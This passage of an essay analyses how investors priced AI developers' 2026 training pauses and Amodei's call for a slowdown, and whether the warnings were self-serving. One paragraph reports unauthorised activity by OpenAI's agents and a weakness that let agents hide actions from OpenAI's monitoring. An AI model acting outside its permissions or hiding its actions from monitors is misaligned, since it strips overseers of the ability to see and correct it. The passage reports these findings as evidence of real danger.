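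The Wall Street Journal reported in April that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. SoftBank's shares fell more than 9%, CoreWeave's 5.8% and Oracle's 4%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Worries Have Returned to Wall Street. Now Come Earnings*. SoftBank's shares fell by about as much after Amodei's call. The report and the call both gave investors reason to expect slower growth at OpenAI. The attack gave them less reason, at least until OpenAI paused training in August.

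The second pause became widely known over the weekend before 28 September. The S&P 500 fell 0.8% that Monday, but La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026) attributes the fall to bond yields, which had reached their highest level in about two decades. Nvidia's shares rose because the company had announced a very large buyback. The high yields and the buyback would have hidden any effect of the pause on AI shares.

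### What private investors offered OpenAI

OpenAI's investors had far more at stake in its pauses than the average Nasdaq shareholder. They valued the company at $852 billion in March. At the end of September, after both pauses had begun, OpenAI was in talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. 新智元's *踩刹车，但OpenAI要再融2000亿* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg's account, describes the deal as driven mainly by investors and as a substitute for the postponed IPO.

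This is good evidence that the pauses hadn't scared every investor away, but investors may still have taken the dangers into account. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reportedly risen by more than 70% since early July, to nearly $70 billion, and growth that fast could easily outweigh a discount for safety risks.

The talks were also at an early stage. On 2 November, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that OpenAI was falling short of its fundraising goals. The shortfall may have had nothing to do with safety. In October, OpenAI had told investors that its revenue was $50 billion a year. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, investors would have paid 28 times revenue instead of the 20 times implied by the earlier reports, which would be reason enough to hesitate.

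On the day its shares fell because of Amodei's call for a slowdown, Nvidia was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic (International Business Times, *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%*). Nvidia would lose sales in a real slowdown, but it was apparently still willing to finance Amodei's company. It may have doubted that he would succeed, or wanted a stake in an important customer whatever happened.

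### Why investors kept paying

After Amodei's call, Brad Gerstner argued that investors understood the danger and could price it, writing: "Anthropic will IPO. The market knows how to price risk." The IPO did go ahead. Gerstner's firm, Altimeter Capital, had co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, so he stood to profit if the IPO succeeded.

It is almost impossible to check whether the market priced the risk correctly. If investors saw a 2% chance of an accident that would bankrupt Anthropic, they should have valued a $1.5 trillion company about $30 billion lower. Nobody could detect a 2% discount in a share price that later rose 65% in eight days. Even a correct discount would not account for the harm the accident would do to other people.

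Luria's explanation was that nothing had really slowed down. The developers had not announced a moratorium on training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". Dennis Dick, a trader quoted by Reuters, expected "more of a hiccup" for AI shares. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came out within about two weeks of Amodei's call, which made this scepticism look reasonable.

But investors apparently took the idea of a slowdown somewhat seriously, even if most of them doubted it, because they would have had no reason to sell chip shares if they had been certain that nothing would change. If a real slowdown would reduce chip makers' value by 40%, and the call caused the whole 5.9% fall, investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a slowdown by about 15 percentage points.

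It is also possible that investors believed the pauses were real but didn't expect them to cost much. Hindustan Times argues that slower progress would hardly affect Anthropic's revenue, because its models are already intelligent enough for the businesses that provide most of its income. However, Anthropic has said that new models drive usage. The two claims are compatible only if customers care mainly about having a model as good as their competitors'. In that case, a slowdown across all developers would cost Anthropic little, but a slowdown at Anthropic alone could be very expensive.

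The low cost of OpenAI's pauses is the most convincing explanation for how investors responded to them. An investor could accept an 11-day delay without being careless or unusually good at pricing catastrophe. Doubt about whether Amodei's call would change anything probably mattered more in the response to it.

The closest thing to a direct test came on 30 November, when Anthropic's shares rose despite Amodei's announcement of a training delay. Shareholders evidently didn't panic, but the shares were already recovering from their low, so the delay could have reduced the gain without anyone noticing.

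### Whether the warnings were marketing

Many people doubted the developers' motives. Mint's *US market crash* reports that China dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering" and that President Trump questioned how committed the developers were to slowing down. David Sacks argued that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought slower development was important, they should slow down themselves.

The suspicion is that warnings might either advertise a product by making it sound extraordinarily powerful or lead to rules that keep rivals out. The second possibility is more plausible in Anthropic's case, because makers of cheaper open-weight models were taking business from it and from OpenAI. If a government forced everyone to slow down, those rivals would have a harder time catching up.

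Slowing down has the opposite effect if the leading companies do it alone. The analyst Dan Ives pointed out that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. Slowing down therefore protects Anthropic only if its rivals have to slow down too. Amodei asked for rules that would cover everyone, which fits the suspicion that he is acting out of self-interest, but a sincere person who feared being overtaken by less careful companies would ask for the same rules.

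The timing counts against the idea that the warnings were an advertisement, because Anthropic could have sought attention in a safer way. Amodei spoke when the company was about to sell shares, and his essay could have led the banks handling the flotation to cut its price or postpone it. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, thought Anthropic might seriously reconsider the flotation if AI shares generally came under a "deep, dark cloud". Sacks joked that if the warnings came true, the company could face the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits".

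The dangers were also real. Hugging Face was hacked, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weakness, but they hadn't verified the fix.

Some of the harshest warnings come from people with no interest in selling Anthropic's products, and these warnings seem unlikely to help the company. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over safety in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day the company listed.

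None of this rules out self-interest, since Amodei can sincerely fear AI and also know that his fears make Anthropic look important. A better test of his motives would be whether Anthropic supports rules that burden it more than its rivals. Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees is a small step towards this, though Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence.

### Investors who wanted a slower pace

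Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, according to International Business Times. Microsoft was a large shareholder in OpenAI and had also invested in Anthropic. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company had invested in OpenAI, rejected the call, as did Zuckerberg.

Microsoft buys chips and Nvidia sells them, so the two men's opinions matched their companies' interests. On the Monday morning after the call, Microsoft's shares were up 1.6% and Nvidia's were down more than 3%. Nadella may well have been worried about safety, but his company also had a financial reason to like the idea.

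Supporting an essay is also a much weaker step than pressing a developer to delay a particular model. Investors could have asked for a delay in private without outsiders hearing of it. Gerstner supported Amodei in public but told other investors that the flotation would go ahead. Trevor Noren, the analyst who had warned about misbehaving models, told the Los Angeles Times that flotations were increasingly about "returning value to private market investors". A private investor who expects to sell soon has little reason to ask for a delay that might disrupt the sale.

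Altman seems to have expected public shareholders to make caution harder. He told Bloomberg Television at the end of September that he wanted OpenAI to make its current decisions without the pressures of a listed company. Those decisions presumably included when to release the model it had just held back. As a private company, OpenAI doesn't have to publish quarterly results or deal with a daily share price, but it still has to persuade investors to pay for its chips.
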